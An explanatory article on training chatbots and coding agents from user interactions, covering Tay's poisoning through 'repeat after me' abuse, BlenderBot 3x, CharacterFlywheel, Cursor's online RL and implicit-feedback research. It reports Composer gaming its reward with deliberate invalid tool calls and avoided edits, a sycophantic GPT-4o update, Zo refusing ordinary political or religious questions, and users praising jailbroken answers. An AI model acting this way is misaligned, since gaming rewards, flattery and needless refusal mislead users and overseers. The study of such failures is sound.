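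Tay went offline shortly after midnight, having posted more than 96,000 tweets. At about 100 a minute, they came too fast for any team to read them all before they appeared. Microsoft deleted many of the worst and, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, blocked users who had provoked them. On March 25 it apologized for a "critical oversight" that had let a coordinated group exploit a vulnerability it did not name. Five days later the company accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and the chatbot posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

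### Echoed text and learned text

The "repeat after me" tweets are copies of what users typed, so a program that never learned anything could also have posted them. The Verge searched through Tay's tweets and attributed many of the nastiest to this kind of copying (*Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole*, 2016).

Tay also repeated users' claims in nearly the same words without the "repeat after me" command. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a case study from the University of Texas, describes a user who told Tay that Jews "prolly" carried out the September 11 attacks. Tay soon tweeted the claim as fact. This doesn't prove that Tay learned from the user either, because a chatbot can reuse words from the message it is answering without any change to its weights.

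Better evidence that Tay learned from users would be a phrase that one user taught it and that it later used with someone who hadn't mentioned it. The usual example is Tay's reply to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Nobody had told Tay to repeat this. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) treats the reply as a sign that Tay had internalized the trolls' language. But the words could also have come from the public data Microsoft collected before the launch. The Verge found that Tay called feminism a "cult" and also said it loved feminism, which looks more like imitation of mixed sources than a view users had taught it.

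The blogger first wrote that text entered through the command became part of Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim after searching for cases in which Tay had reused such text and finding none. The search was inconclusive because Microsoft was deleting tweets at the time. In 2020, Microsoft and several other organizations compiled a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Its *Case Studies Page* states that Tay trained on its conversations and that the attack poisoned this data. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for the catalogue, so the statement may reflect inside knowledge. However, the entry cites only Microsoft's apology and the IEEE Spectrum article, and neither explains the mechanism.

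Microsoft expected Tay to improve through "increased interaction", but it never disclosed whether tweets changed the weights that served every user, how quickly any change took effect, or how it filtered the tweets first. Some of its early descriptions would also fit a system that remembered individual users rather than changing shared weights. Tay's website promised that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Walker (2016), in the magazine Reason, quotes a developer who said Tay would get smarter in terms of "how she can speak to you".

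A chatbot that learns live can pick up racist remarks from its users, as people assume Tay did. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a programmer whose own chatbot began to make racist remarks a day or two after launch. The programmer used the logs to trace the remarks to one abusive user. After several months of conversations with other people, the chatbot made such remarks less often but had not stopped.

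### XiaoIce and the narrower lessons

Even in its apology for Tay, Microsoft said that progress required working with many users, often in public. It contrasted Tay with XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014 that was used by about 40 million people. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had also released a similar chatbot in Japan, and that neither chatbot had caused trouble comparable to Tay's. This suggests that contact with the public is not enough on its own to ruin a chatbot.

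The comparison doesn't show that live learning is safe, because Microsoft did not explain in its apology how XiaoIce learned or what filters it had. XiaoIce's users also wanted different things from Tay's. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job. Someone in that position gains little by making the chatbot say something vile, whereas a Twitter user could entertain thousands of people with a screenshot of a vile reply. Microsoft could therefore learn little from XiaoIce's record about how Tay's users would behave.

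The most direct lesson from Tay is that Microsoft's product testing before the launch should have looked for every function that let users dictate the chatbot's words, and either removed it or passed its output through the usual filters. That would have stopped many of the worst tweets whether or not Tay was learning. Microsoft said it had stress-tested Tay to make talking to it a positive experience, which is a different aim from finding out what hostile users could make it do. Its later chatbot, Zo, shut down conversations about politics and religion. This protects the company but turns away people with ordinary questions about either subject.

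A developer should also be wary of training a chatbot to imitate whatever its users write. A tenant who asks for help with a deposit, for example, is not demonstrating how an assistant should reply. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points to an exception in LIGHT, a fantasy text game in which training on the players' own lines greatly improved the model. Players and model both had to stay in character, and the game scored players on how well they did it.

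### BlenderBot 3 and 3x

Meta's BlenderBot 3 is a well-documented example of batch learning. In August 2022, Meta released the chatbot, which has 175 billion weights, on a public website for adults in the United States. Shuster and colleagues described its learning as continual, but explained in a footnote that they would train it in large successive batches and that conversations would not update the model live.

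Visitors agreed to let Meta release their conversations for research, but could untick a box to exclude a particular conversation. They could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the site prompted them for a reason, such as that the reply was off topic, nonsensical or rude. The system used a safety classifier and a keyword list to check both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If either looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject.

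The follow-up paper, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023), described BlenderBot 3x. It covered about 227,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. Roughly a quarter counted as adversarial, meaning the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Paid workers rated 75% of users' messages as good in ordinary conversations, but only 46% in adversarial ones. Ratings of the chatbot's replies varied less, at 86% and 77%.

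Users' hostility depended partly on publicity. A small advertised trial before the launch had far fewer adversarial conversations. After news articles and social media posts appeared, many visitors wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook and the company's chief executive. A model that updated itself every day would have learned from whoever the publicity attracted.

Xu and colleagues first tried several ways to use the conversations on a version with 3 billion weights. They scored the results with a reward model and compared them with replies that experts had written. The reward model rated 83.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good.

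| What the training added | Replies rated good by the reward model | Overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All users' messages, as examples to imitate | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All the chatbot's replies, as examples to imitate | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| The chatbot's replies, sorted by the reward model into good and bad | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, plus a second round with newly generated replies | 94.5% | 17.8 |

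Imitating users made the model worse, and imitating all of its own earlier replies barely helped. The large gains came from raising the probability of good replies and lowering that of bad ones. The reward model both sorted the data and scored the results, so the scores in the middle column probably overstate how well these methods work. Overlap with experts' replies is a more independent measure, and it improved less.

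The team ran three rounds of training on the full-size model. Paid workers rated 85.3% of the original model's replies as good, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the successive rounds. The share they rated inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Between rounds, the researchers reviewed the errors and found that the reward model was missing some poor replies. They added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and raised the confidence required to use a label, whereas an automatic loop would have kept using the faulty labels.

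The workers judged replies to only 213 conversations, all with safe contexts, but visitors to the public site also preferred the new model. Over 957 conversations, visitors gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's replies and 2.12% of the old model's. They gave a thumbs-down to 1.40% of the new model's replies and 1.63% of the old model's.

In the small-model experiments, training on the sorted replies improved replies on average but reduced the share of safe answers in the most hostile conversations from 64.2% to 59.8%. The team found this offline, before real users used the model, and raised the share above 99% by adding examples of what to say in such conversations.

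Meta released about 5.9 million de-identified messages and 154,000 pieces of feedback, so that researchers elsewhere could try other methods on them. Meta took ten months to go from launching the chatbot to publishing its successor. During that time OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people began to expect much more of a chatbot than they had when Meta collected most of its data.

### The case for speed

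Meta's later CharacterFlywheel project gives some of the best evidence that conversations lose value with age. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of one model, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the newer prompts did 10.6% better on engagement depth and 1.6% better on breadth.

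A likely reason is that each prompt contains the conversation so far, including the old model's replies. Suppose version 9 opens every chat with three jokes and version 10 doesn't. Prompts from version 9 would then train the next model to continue conversations that no longer occur.

The team's reward models were also less accurate on new data. A model trained on annotators' choices up to September 23, 2024 agreed with 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch, but with only 57.2% in a batch from October 18. Across the project, reward models typically scored 55% to 60% on later batches when annotators compared replies to existing conversations. When the annotators had held the conversations themselves, the models typically scored 50% to 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

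These results support frequent retraining, but they don't show that daily retraining would work better than monthly. The September model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the October, November and December batches. Its accuracy dropped immediately and then stayed roughly level, whereas a model going steadily out of date would have done worse each month. Nie and colleagues infer that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. If so, a developer needs new judgments for each batch, which take annotators time to produce.

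Meta made its gains with about one release a month, which left time for a seven-day A/B test of each version. The user-traffic reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. But in the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. A loop that relied on that reward model alone would have rated version 12 the team's biggest improvement. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has overfit to the reward model.

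### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new models much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025).

They explain the training signal with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

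0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training uses a policy gradient, which estimates how a change in the weights would affect the average reward:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

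Here θ stands for the weights, J(θ) is the average reward, s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, R(s, a) is the reward, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the model gives to that action in that state. Actions with a positive reward become more likely, and those with a negative reward become less likely.

The average E covers actions taken by the current model. Once an update changes the weights, the suggestions already collected belong to an older model and no longer give the right average. Statistical corrections can make slightly old data usable, but they become less reliable the more the model has changed. Cursor instead releases the new model and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle.

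The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Most of the benefit came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands to complete whole tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training and release cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version automatically and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Because Cursor tests each version before releasing it, this is very fast batch learning, despite the name "real-time".

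In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. Cursor gave no margins of error. These improvements are modest compared with those from CharacterFlywheel's best releases, though a company that can update several times a day may accumulate many small gains.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples received no penalty. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Anyone who selects conversations for training can make the same mistake, since a filter that removes failed conversations also removes the penalty for failing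 in that way.

The agent also learned to avoid penalties for bad code by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since part of its reward depended on its edits. Cursor noticed during monitoring that the agent was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. In the simplified Tab example, a reward of zero for doing nothing works well because a programmer often wants no suggestion. But someone who has given an agent a job wants it done, so the agent shouldn't be able to avoid a penalty by putting the work off.

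### Why code suits fast loops better than conversation

A programmer's reaction to an edit is quick and fairly easy to interpret. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, and an edit that stays in a project was at least acceptable to someone who needed it to work. The tenant with the disputed deposit might thank the chatbot within seconds for a letter, but the landlord's answer could take weeks, and the chatbot's developer would probably never see it.

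A computer can also test code in seconds by running it and checking the output, which lets Cursor screen a new version several times a day. No comparable test can show whether a reply to a grieving person was kind or advice about a marriage was wise, so the developer has to rely on people or a reward model.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. A programmer sees a bad suggestion before accepting it and can undo it afterwards. A person who asks a chatbot about medicine may not notice the error, or may prefer the wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because they are trying to get something done and will not tolerate it. This argument is persuasive for broken tool calls but much less so for flattery, which many users enjoy.

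Troublemakers also have less to gain from corrupting a code model. To teach Composer a bad habit, a saboteur would have to repeatedly keep bad edits in a project, and those choices would be mixed with those of a very large number of honest users. Nobody else would see the result right away. Tay responded publicly to its attackers within moments, and others joined in when they saw that the attacks worked.

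Even for code, a quick reaction can mislead. A programmer may accept an edit with a security flaw and leave it in place for a year, and the loop would record this as a success. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and get feedback from users less often, perhaps every few hours. They think this feedback will be clearer because it will apply to finished work, but it will also slow the loop.

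### Memory for one user

Live learning is attractive partly because people want a chatbot to remember a correction immediately, but this doesn't require changing the weights. BlenderBot 3 kept a long-term memory in ordinary text. When a user mentioned having a black cat, the system could store a short summary such as "I have a black cat" and add it to the model's input when relevant. Users could open the memory and read it.

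A memory like this affects only one person's conversations, and the developer can delete it without retraining anything. If the tenant says that letters should always be under 150 words, the chatbot can store that at once. The developer can decide later whether enough users want shorter letters to justify changing the shared model. Changing the weights immediately would impose one tenant's preference on everybody, including users who need a long letter.

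Personal memory still needs limits because it can store a false belief or a sensitive detail, and a chatbot that posts in public can repeat one user's harmful input to everyone. Tay's website might suggest that it kept separate memories of its users. Even if it did, that alone would not have kept the contents of those memories off Twitter.

### Choosing the interval

The examples so far cover a wide range of intervals between collecting conversations and releasing a model trained on them.

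| Interval | Example | What it gains | Checks it leaves time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds or minutes | Live learning, as many people believe Tay worked | Corrections reach all users almost at once | Automatic filters |
| 1.5 to 5 hours | Cursor's Tab and Composer | Reactions to the current model, or very nearly | Automated tests and monitoring of unusual behaviour |
| About a month | CharacterFlywheel | Recent prompts and new annotations | Human review, deliberate attacks by testers and a seven-day A/B test |
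| Several months | BlenderBot 3x | A large collection and several rounds of training | Detailed annotation and error analysis between rounds |

Rare failures are hard to catch in a short cycle. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies, testers need to read about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one. At one reply a minute, this takes 500 hours, so a five-hour cycle would need 100 readers. A classifier could finish in time, but it would find only the kinds of failure that its developers had already thought of.

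Slow effects are even harder to detect. A company that releases a model every five hours produces about 34 versions a week, so it can't run a seven-day A/B test on each one. It could keep some users on a fixed version and compare them with users who receive every update. That would show whether a week of updates had done harm, but not which update was responsible. By then, most users would already have received any harmful versions.

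A longer interval between updates also hinders attackers. When a model changes once a month, trolls can't immediately see whether their messages have had any effect, and the developer can run algorithms to detect trolls before training begins.

Releasing a new version every few weeks seems a sensible starting point for a general chatbot. Between releases, the developer can still sample new prompts every day, ask annotators to judge the current model's replies, and retrain the reward model as their judgments arrive. This keeps much of the benefit that Nie and colleagues measured. If an urgent fault appears before the next release, the developer can change a filter, or go back to the previous version if it has been kept ready.

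Updates every few hours make more sense for a narrow feature such as code completion, where users' actions show fairly clearly whether a suggestion was good and mistakes are easy to undo. A slow schedule doesn't guarantee a good release. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o in 2025 and still had to withdraw it because it flattered users, so extra testing time helps only if testers look for the right problems.

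## Reading approval and dissatisfaction from conversations

A developer has to work out which answers in the logs served users well. Rating buttons help little because few people press them. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users are willing to rate answers. Everyone else leaves implicit feedback through what they type, change or click next, or by doing nothing.

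Researchers have trained models on this feedback, with conflicting results. Much of the disagreement arises because they compared their trained models with different baselines.

### Eight kinds of implicit feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback in users' messages into five kinds, listed in the first five rows below. The other three rows are actions. All the examples come from the tenant who wants a landlord to return a £900 deposit.

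| Kind | Example | Obvious meaning | Other possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Perfect, thank you" | The letter is good | The tenant is polite, or is pleased to get something the model should have refused |
| Repeating or rephrasing | The tenant asks for the same letter in new words | The model misunderstood | The original request was unclear |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "It was £900, not £90" | The model got a fact wrong | The tenant is mistaken |
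| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | Something in the letter is false | The tenant dislikes a true statement |
| Asking for clarification | "Does that apply in Scotland?" | The answer left out something important | A good answer prompted a new question |
| Editing the answer | The tenant deletes a threat to go to court | The threat was unwelcome | The tenant knows something the model was never told |
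| Regenerating the answer | The tenant clicks a button for another version | The letter was poor | The tenant wants several versions to choose from |
| Leaving | The tenant closes the chat | The letter is ready to send | The tenant has given up |

All users eventually leave a conversation, but researchers interpret their leaving in opposite ways. Jin and colleagues say praise is rare because users often stop writing once they are satisfied. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing why AI agents fail, counts an abrupt exit as a sign of dissatisfaction as strong as a thumbs-down. Both may be right in their own settings, since a user who asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru has no reason to stay once it answers, but one who leaves an agent in the middle of a database query has probably run into a problem.

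A user's actions before leaving can help show whether they were satisfied. A tenant who copies a letter the model wrote and then leaves probably means to use it, but might paste it into another chatbot to have it fixed.

Edits can be more informative when they correct mistakes, because the original and edited versions then form a pair of worse and better answers. But some edits only fill in details, as when a tenant replaces "[date]" with "3 May" in a letter. An unedited letter is also weak evidence of approval, because the tenant may have abandoned it or changed it after pasting it into an email, where the developer can't see the edits.

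A user's thanks can also mislead. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes the "polite give-up", in which a user stops trying but stays courteous. It suggests looking at actions such as purchases and cancelled bookings, which people don't do to be polite, though these may come much later. It also advises developers to trust a verdict only when the user can check the result, and to ignore unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean. The tenant can easily see that a letter is too long, but their praise for its legal argument is much weaker evidence because they are less able to check it.

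The same words can also mean different things at different points in a chat. A "thanks" after eight attempts, for example, may express relief more than approval. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that satisfaction fell most when a user kept asking for the same thing and the answers became less and less relevant.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) compared what users wrote with what the same users reported feeling. The users marked 17.8% of the cases as dissatisfying. On a measure that summarizes a detector's precision across all thresholds, random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best detector scored up to 15 points higher. Users' messages contain clues to hidden dissatisfaction, but a developer who relied on them would make many mistakes.

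### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Most public research on implicit feedback uses either WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about the same size. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations with 25 models, collected through Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that Arena and WildChat users had different aims. Arena users mainly wanted to test models, so their chats are shorter and contain more trick questions and ill-defined tasks. WildChat users more often had a real task to complete, and their instructions are longer and more complex. Neither group represents the users of an ordinary chatbot.

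Complaints far outnumber compliments in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in the remaining 223, only nine of which were praise. In WildChat, Jin and colleagues classified 1.25% of user messages as positive feedback. Peng and colleagues found positive feedback in 1% of a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, and about 86% of the messages they classed as neutral were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

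Estimates of how often users complain vary much more, because researchers define complaints differently. *DRIFT* reports dissatisfaction in 12% of 88,920 WildChat conversations, using labels from GPT-4. Liu and colleagues used a broader definition that included rephrasing and requests for clarification. They found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages from WildChat and 43 of 74 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. From the fifth message on, they found it in 85 of 86 WildChat messages and 24 of 25 from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

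### How well people and models recognize feedback

Those figures come from 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, in which Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first. They later dropped one because of a labeling error. Earlier annotators had marked only the messages that contained feedback, so their labels can't be used to measure how often a detector reports feedback where there is none.

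Two of the researchers labeled about 54 of the conversations separately to see how far they agreed. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or absent. It fell to 0.60 when the annotators also had to choose among the kinds of negative feedback. If they would have agreed on half the messages by chance, a kappa of 0.70 means they agreed on 85% and disagreed on 15%.

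Models do considerably worse. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, definitions and worked examples and asked it to find the feedback. On the fully labeled conversations, 61.1% of the messages it marked contained feedback (precision), and it found 35.9% of all the feedback (recall). At these rates, in a log with 1,000 pieces of feedback, it would find 359, miss 641, and wrongly mark about 229 other messages.

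The same detector had 100% precision and 69.2% recall on short excerpts that researchers had picked because they contained feedback. A developer who tests a detector only on such excerpts will badly overestimate its accuracy. The detector had particular trouble identifying praise in full conversations, where only 25.8% of the messages it marked as praise were praise.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had similar trouble with Mixtral, an openly available model, which reached 43% precision and 58% recall on their 300 conversations. Asking for confidence scores didn't help, because the model gave its highest score to over 96% of its detections. Without definitions of the kinds of feedback, it marked 693 passages, none of which matched those the annotators had marked. It often marked the user's opening request, which can't be feedback because it comes before any answer.

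### What users praise and criticize

Even a perfect detector of user approval would not show whether the approval was deserved. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that drew praise, 1,000 that drew criticism and 1,000 random ones from each collection, and scored their toxicity with an automatic tool. In both collections, the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. The researchers read some of them and found that users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused.

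They also scored how specific, complex and realistic the prompts were. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, random prompts averaged 0.311, criticized ones 0.231 and praised ones 0.181. Many of the praised prompts were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, with compliments as encouragement. WildChat showed no such pattern, and its praised prompts scored slightly higher than random ones (0.331 against 0.314). Selecting conversations that users praised would therefore yield quite different material from the two collections.

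Peng and colleagues found cases in which a user criticized the model for correctly refusing a sensitive request, but most complaints in the data Liu and colleagues examined were about something else. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every group, and were about equally common among answers that users praised and answers they criticized.

### Turning a correction into a preference pair

A developer can train on criticism such as the tenant's complaint about the first letter. Let x be the original request, which set a 150-word limit, and let y⁻ be the 400-word letter that cited a law that does not exist.

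The developer shows a model the request, the letter and the complaint, and asks it to revise the letter. For this step, Jin and colleagues instruct the model not to mention the feedback, and to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. The result, y⁺, is a 130-word letter without the law. The developer then removes the complaint and stores y⁺ and y⁻ as the chosen and rejected answers to x.

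With direct preference optimization, the loss for this pair is

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a letter, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes the short letter 148 times as likely as before and the long one 1/148 as likely, the bracket is about 10, because the logarithm of 148 is about 5. With β = 0.1, the loss then falls to 0.31.

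This is a fair lesson because the tenant was complaining about requirements that were already part of the request. The request stated the word limit, and anyone who asks for a letter to a landlord expects any law it cites to be real.

### When the second message adds a requirement

Suppose the first letter was fine, and the tenant replied, "Add that my solicitor will be in touch." A detector may well count this as dissatisfaction. The revised letter mentions the solicitor, and the developer removes the tenant's reply and stores the pair as before. Because the tenant didn't mention a solicitor in the original request, the pair teaches the model that a letter is better if it invents one, and another tenant may then send a landlord a letter that threatens action by a solicitor who doesn't exist.

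Real follow-ups are often like this. One WildChat user asked for 20 summer camp themes, got them, and then asked for 20 more, telling the model to "make them creative". Jin and colleagues classify this message as a new attempt with feedback, although the first list may have done exactly what the user asked. Another user requested a 2,000-word essay and then complained, "i said 2000 + word". The essay may well have been too short, but the user hadn't originally asked for more than 2,000 words.

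Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which compares the model's probabilities before and after it reads the user's next message, runs the same risk even though it involves no rewriting. In one of their examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the method penalizes words such as "Hey" and "Quick" in the first draft. The researchers expect the model to write more formal work emails in future, which is an improvement only if other people want formal emails too. The method copes well with changes of subject. When the next message was an unrelated arithmetic question, the probabilities hardly changed, so the model learned almost nothing from it.

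Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, offer a way to separate corrections from additions. Let V(x) be the set of all answers that fully satisfy the original request, and V(x; c) the answers in that set that also satisfy a comment c. They sort comments as follows:

- **Fix:** V(x; c) = V(x). Every valid answer already had to satisfy the comment, like the tenant's word limit.
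- **Spec:** V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty. The comment picks out some valid answers over others, like the mention of a solicitor.
- **Null:** The comment is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something else.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, split real users' follow-ups into separate comments and labeled 19.4% of them Fix, 42.9% Spec and 37.7% Null. If those labels are roughly right, only the Fix comments, about one in five, support changing how a model answers everybody.

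Li and colleagues train the model's default behaviour on Fix comments only. A separate component learns from Spec comments when an answer needs refinement. Training the default behaviour on both kinds lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality, from 66.35 to 64.61. A simpler remedy is to add the new requirement to the prompt before making the pair. If x says that the tenant's solicitor will be in touch, the pair teaches the model to follow an instruction that is in the prompt.

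### Training on praise and complaints

Liu and colleagues tested several ways of training two small models on this feedback: Vicuna-7B, which was already a chatbot, and Mistral-7B, which had little ability to hold a conversation. One method, KTO, makes answers that users praised more likely and answers they criticized less likely, without needing pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the other methods, the small models were trained to imitate new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to 20,000 prompts. The prompts were either chosen at random or chosen because users had criticized the original answers. For prompts chosen because of criticism, GPT-4o-mini wrote one set of answers without seeing the criticism and another after reading it.

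Each cell below gives the WildBench score, then the MT-Bench score. WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users, averaging about 500 tokens. MT-Bench has 80 shorter questions that researchers wrote.

| Training | Vicuna, LMSYS data | Vicuna, WildChat data | Mistral, LMSYS data | Mistral, WildChat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 / 6.09 | 26.0 / 6.09 | −19.01 / 3.09 | −19.01 / 3.09 |
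| KTO on praised and criticized answers | 21.33 / 6.09 | 24.29 / 6.15 | −18.81 / 3.88 | 11.72 / 5.08 |
| New answers to random prompts | 28.90 / 6.37 | 28.74 / 6.19 | 49.02 / 6.02 | 56.16 / 5.96 |
| New answers to criticized prompts | 28.65 / 6.53 | 27.97 / 6.38 | 48.97 / 5.87 | 51.66 / 5.77 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 24.47 / 6.68 | 23.38 / 6.86 | 41.47 / 5.86 | 31.80 / 6.32 |

Training Vicuna towards praised answers and away from criticized ones made it worse on WildBench with both datasets. Training on new answers to random prompts gave the best result in every WildBench column. Its lead over training on new answers to criticized prompts was usually tiny, and was statistically significant only for Mistral with WildChat data. Its lead over training on answers that used the complaint was significant in all four columns.

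On MT-Bench, answers that used the complaints beat answers to random prompts in three of the four columns. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess at unstated wishes may help with short, loosely worded questions but hurt when a request already spells out what the user wants.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's two answers to each criticized prompt. Given only the original request, the reward model scored the answer that used the complaint higher 19% of the time for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 9% for WildChat. Given the complaint as well, it did so 48% and 44% of the time. The rewritten answers addressed the complaint more and the original request less, which is the same problem as in the example of the tenant's solicitor.

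A complaint suggests that the old model failed, but that doesn't make the prompt especially useful for training when a stronger model writes the new answer. The request may have been too vague for any model, or the stronger model's answers to ordinary prompts may already teach what was missing. Choosing only criticized chats also leaves out everyone who asked once and left. A developer with a stronger model should therefore start with a random sample of suitable prompts and add more criticized ones only if they improve results on realistic tests.

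### More favourable results

Four other research groups report gains from implicit feedback. The most elaborate method is UNO, from *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Users | Training | Main comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Real, from LMSYS-Chat-1M | Imitating about 8,400 praised answers | The same models without chat training | Won 69% to 81.5% of comparisons |
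| Jin and colleagues | Real, from WildChat; simulated for mathematics | Pairs of original and rewritten answers | Llama-3.1-8B before training | From 32.5% to 52.0% wins against ChatGPT's original answers |
| *DRIFT* | Real, from WildChat | Criticized answers as rejected, the model's own new answers as chosen | Two Qwen2.5 models before training | From 48.66 to 51.69 and from 55.08 to 58.30 on WildBench |
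| Wang, Su and colleagues | Mostly simulated | Rules drawn from feedback, with separate treatment for doubtful cases | Qwen3-8B and phi-4 before training | 0.8 to 6.1 points on four groups of tasks |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the easiest baseline to beat because their starting models could continue text but had not learned to chat. Almost any decent conversations would have helped. GPT-4 preferred Mistral-7B trained on random chats to the starting model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for Mistral-7B trained on praised chats. Adding criticized answers with KTO raised the 78% to 79%. Vicuna could already chat, which may be why the same method did not help it in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

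As a control, Jin and colleagues had Llama write new answers to the same requests without seeing the original answer or the complaint, then trained it on those. This raised its win rate from 32.5% to 46.3%, compared with 52.0% when Llama had read the complaints before writing the answers. So about 14 of the 20 points did not depend on what users had said was wrong. The complaints helped more with personalization, where the model trained with them scored 7.9 points higher than the control when both also received a summary of the user's preferences. The judge was an OpenAI model, but ten human participants also preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

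In the mathematics experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong but did not correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users' complaints were based on errors that people had already marked, so they were far more reliable than complaints from real users.

*DRIFT* uses each ChatGPT answer that a user criticized as the rejected answer. For the chosen answer, the model being trained generates a new answer using the complaint, and it does this again each round as it improves. DRIFT outperformed SPIN, which trains the model to imitate answers users liked. SPIN lowered the smaller model's WildBench score to 42.86 after one round and 37.86 after two, possibly because the model kept training on a fixed set of old answers.

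It's less clear that users' dissatisfaction caused the gain. Wang, Li and colleagues also tried their method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, with no user complaints. The larger model scored 59.27 on WildBench, slightly higher than with real complaints. Hiding the complaint from the model while it wrote new answers also made little difference. The benefit may come mostly from contrasting a capable model's new answers with weaker old ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the smaller model's win rate rose by 9 points, but by only 3 after correcting for answer length.

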